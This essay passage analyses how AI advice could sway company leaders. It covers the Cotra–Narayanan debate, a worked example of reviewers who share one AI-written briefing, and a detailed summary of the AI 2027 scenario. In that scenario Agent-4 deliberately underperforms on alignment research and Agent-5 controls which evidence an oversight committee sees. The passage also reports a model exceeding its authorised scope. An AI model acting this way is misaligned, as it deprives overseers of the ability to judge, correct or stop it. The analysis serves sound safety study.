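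He compared AI to the internet, without which no company could compete today. As AI takes over some tasks, he expects people's jobs to shift towards whatever it still can't do. He thinks this will happen over decades, and that it is premature to plan for companies run entirely by AI. He also doubts that being good at running a company is a fixed ability that a system could have, because success depends on having an edge over competitors, and a model they all use wouldn't provide one.

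The point about competition is a good reason to doubt that AI will make one company unbeatable. It is less reassuring about influence, because a model that gives nobody an advantage can still push everyone who consults it in the same direction. The comparison with the internet has a similar weakness, because an executive who asks one model gets a single recommendation instead of the conflicting sources a web search would turn up.

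A forum post, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, objects that a technology is not normal if the head of Apple could hand it most of his decisions. A commenter replies that executives might defer to many narrow systems instead of one general one. That would be safer if the systems came from different developers and had different faults. But an AI developer's staff mostly use their own company's models, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so.

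Cotra's main worry was that AI developers would use AI almost exclusively to speed up AI research, so that most of its effects on the rest of the world would arrive late and all at once. This might take only a few years, and outsiders would have little warning because the change would happen inside the companies. She thought that she and Narayanan were asking different questions. The most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and law firms, determine when AI replaces the last human worker, but the least cautious could determine where the first explosive consequences appear. Narayanan agreed that this was a key disagreement, and predicted that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies.

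Cotra then proposed a test. Suppose outsiders could see how AI companies used their own systems, including internal experiments, logs and staff surveys, and saw the companies rapidly defer to AI across very broad areas. The systems would be working at the level of team leaders, handling procurement and moving significant amounts of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.

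By October 2026, developers had met part of this test. The change was rapid, with Claude going from leading less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research to leading 26% in six months. Staff also defer to AI beyond programming, when they design experiments, evaluate safety and prepare for meetings. But Anthropic and OpenAI both say that people still choose the priorities. The clearest public example of AI handling procurement and money is the small office shop that Claude ran for Anthropic. Narayanan could reasonably say that this falls well short of what Cotra described.

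The companies also chose what to publish, whereas Cotra imagined being able to see everything. Narayanan strongly supported that kind of transparency and said it would make change more gradual for outsiders, because they would see it coming. Each figure that developers publish about their internal use therefore gives some evidence for Cotra's fear and makes the world slightly less likely to be caught unprepared.

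A more basic difficulty is that most of the test's signs concern authority that companies formally give to AI. An executive who asks a model about every major decision and follows its advice 95 times out of 100 still has all his formal authority, and the company's records would show him approving each decision. Cotra's logs might show how often he consulted the model, but not what he would have decided without it. Finding that out would require him to write down his own choice before asking the model, at least for a sample of decisions.

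### When several people have to approve

A company can protect itself against one misled executive by requiring several people to approve important decisions. Suppose four reviewers examine each proposal, any one of them can block it, and each misses a bad proposal 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all four will miss a bad proposal only about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴).

Now suppose that all four prepare by reading the same briefing, which the company's AI system wrote, and that 10% of the time a bad proposal's briefing misleads all of them. Each reviewer still misses 30% of bad proposals overall. For this to be true, each must miss about 22% of them when the briefing isn't misleading, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.3. The chance that all four miss a bad proposal is then:

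0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222⁴ ≈ 0.102

The failure rate has risen from 0.8% to about 10%. No individual reviewer has become any worse, so a company that tested them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't help much, because even a hundred people who read the same briefing would all be misled 10% of the time.

Reviewers who don't read the briefing help a great deal. If three of the four read it and the fourth works independently from the original data, with the same 30% miss rate, the chance that all four miss falls to 3.3%. With two independent reviewers, it falls to 1.3%. These reviewers don't have to be cleverer than their colleagues, but they need time to examine the data themselves, and the briefing was supposed to save that time.

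These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often the briefing misleads everyone. If it does so 1% of the time, all four reviewers miss a bad proposal in 1.7% of cases, which is still low but about twice the 0.8% for independent reviewers. That 0.8% is also too optimistic for most companies, because colleagues already share deadlines, hopes and blind spots. An AI briefing might help them catch more bad proposals if it included something none of them wanted to hear.

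The voting rule also matters. Ten independent reviewers who each had a veto would almost never let a bad proposal through. If approval needed only six of the ten votes, they would approve about 5% of bad proposals, or about 11% if they shared the misleading briefing. A majority vote lets a company act despite a few stubborn objectors, but those objectors are sometimes the only people who have noticed the problem.

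A company might replace the independent human with a second AI system that criticises the first one's briefing. Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about how far people can rely on this. Narayanan expected defences to improve along with the systems they guard against. Cotra worried that misaligned systems might coordinate, in which case people couldn't count on some AIs to keep others in check. Even without coordination, the second system might share the first one's faults.

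### How leaders come to depend on their system in *AI 2027*

The most detailed account of leaders losing control in this way is fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented company, OpenBrain, as it develops models named Agent-1 to Agent-5. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that much of it is guesswork. Co-author Eli Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis is valuable even if it is unlikely. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variation on the scenario, notes that 2027 was the team's most likely single year for superhuman AI but not its median forecast, and that the story depends more on how fast AI improves than on when this begins.

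In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Agent-3 advises OpenBrain in June 2027 on allocating its resources and on relations with the government. Leaders are sceptical at first but defer to it more as it proves useful and builds a strong record on short-term decisions. This assumes that people will extend their trust from decisions they can score to ones they can't, much as Barnes expected of people with a helpful assistant. The scenario is restrained on this point, since Agent-3's sycophancy makes it less useful for decisions whose effects are hard to judge.

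Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this trust to grow more slowly. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that much of what an organisation knows is never written down, so AI has to learn it through experience within each organisation. This is a good reason to expect slow progress in a hospital or a law firm, but a weaker one at an AI developer, where the model already works alongside staff all day and the engineers who could adapt it to the company work there too.

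By September, OpenBrain has built Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and has aims of its own. Agent-3, which helps monitor it, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if it had been devoting some of its ability to sabotaging them. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. Safety researchers write a memo asking the company to stop using Agent-4. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

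This stage requires that training produces a system with consistent aims that differ from its developer's, that the warning signs alarm specialists but are too weak to convince leaders, and that a competitor is close. By this time OpenBrain has also put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity and much of its daily operation, which is the part Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. A company that followed their advice would not have given Agent-4 so much control.

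The two teams agree about this for current systems. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement that Narayanan and Kapoor also signed, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) say that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, and they count technology companies among these. They also say that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and be cautious about trusting it. The two teams disagree about future systems. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect other methods of control to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, so they consider solving alignment essential.

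A ban on autonomous control would have kept Agent-4 out of OpenBrain's security systems. It would not have stopped Agent-3 from advising on strategy, because an adviser doesn't control anything autonomously. Although the broader recommendation to limit trust covers advice, it is far harder to enforce, because an auditor can check whether a model has permission to change a company's passwords but can't easily check how much an executive trusts it.

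In October, somebody leaks the memo to The New York Times. Congress sends subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with OpenBrain's management. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but gives up after employees protest. The committee hears both sides and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 internally.

Until the vote, the outside world responds much as it should according to the objection. Monitoring detects a problem, researchers report it, an insider tells the press, and the government steps in. One changed vote would have produced a tie. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a second ending that starts at this point and leaves people in control, so the outcome isn't inevitable in their account.

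Human researchers and executives, rather than Agent-4, persuade the committee by arguing that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give China the lead. Agent-4 influences the decision indirectly. It has been deliberately underperforming on the small part of alignment research that might have exposed it, so the four members on the losing side have no conclusive evidence to present.

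In November, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's aims. Agent-5 can read the company's emails and internal messages. It understands which evidence would alarm the committee and which would reassure it, and makes sure that only the reassuring evidence appears. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they intentionally don't claim that a superintelligent AI could convince anyone of anything. They think their story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because the committee had decided months earlier that things were probably fine.

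Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion therefore doesn't rule out this step, which depends more on Agent-5 controlling the evidence than on it arguing well. The step assumes that nearly all of the committee's information comes from the system or from monitoring tools that the system helped design. In terms of the calculation above, all the reviewers share one briefing, which the system has written to win their approval. A few people running their own experiments on a separate computer could break the system's control of the evidence, if they still understood the research well enough to know what to test.

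The step also assumes that AI research speeds up enormously. In the story, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work at about 50 times human speed, and people can barely follow what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the main limits on AI lie outside the system, don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. They acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, expects a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years, and thinks it would make Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. This disagreement probably matters more than any other to whether the second half of the story could happen. The first half, in which leaders grow used to a useful adviser, requires a much smaller speedup.

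By December, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders are using Agent-5 for hours a day, and losing it would feel like losing both a laptop and a best friend. When it advises them, it plays down arguments for actions that would go against its interests. By mid-2028 the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, and the armed forces have begun taking people out of the loop.

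Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest against the idea that governments would hand sensitive decisions to a new kind of system within weeks. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. It is hard to believe that governments with this record would move so fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the hurry to fear of China, and wartime governments do sometimes move much faster than usual.

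The scenario itself suggests that capturing the company wouldn't be enough. In December 2027, when Agent-5 already dominates OpenBrain, Kokotajlo and colleagues still think people could probably shut it down if it attempted an open coup. To be safe from a shutdown, it needs the government's trust, and later factories and weapons. The two sides therefore agree that a system which influences only its developer's leaders still depends on the outside world, but they disagree about how long the outside world would resist it.

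### Refusals in 2026

Real executives sometimes stop, unlike OpenBrain's leaders, who always find a reason to continue. In September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release it, and its rivals might not have waited. The decision is evidence against assuming that competition will always lead executives to explain away a warning.

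Staff can also push back, as employees at AI developers did in a 2026 letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Employees willing to challenge the pace of development are unlikely to follow a model's advice without question when they can see that something is wrong. A letter also reaches people outside the company, such as politicians and journalists, whom an internal model can't reach. But pressure from staff doesn't always make a company more careful. In *AI 2027*, employees' protests protect the chief executive, who then proposes the compromise that lets OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

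Both cases concern risks that people already knew about. OpenAI's tests could show that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authorised scope because OpenAI could compare its actions with a set limit. No such limit exists for advice to launch in March or to prefer one training method, because the executive has the authority to choose the date and the researcher has the authority to choose the method. The tests would not have detected slanted advice from a model that stayed within its scope, and employees can't write a letter about a bias that none of them has noticed.

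Shelving a public release also doesn't by itself stop a company's staff from using the model. If they kept consulting it, the decision would protect customers, but the model could still influence the world through staff. The company would also lose the evidence that public use provides.

A company could get better evidence of whether leaders resist a model's advice by recording, for a year, each time they rejected its recommendation and why. It could then see whether they overruled the model as often on strategy as on technical questions, where they can check the results. If they almost never overruled it on strategy, its advice might have been good, or they might have stopped judging it. To tell which, the company would need some people to make the same decisions without the model.
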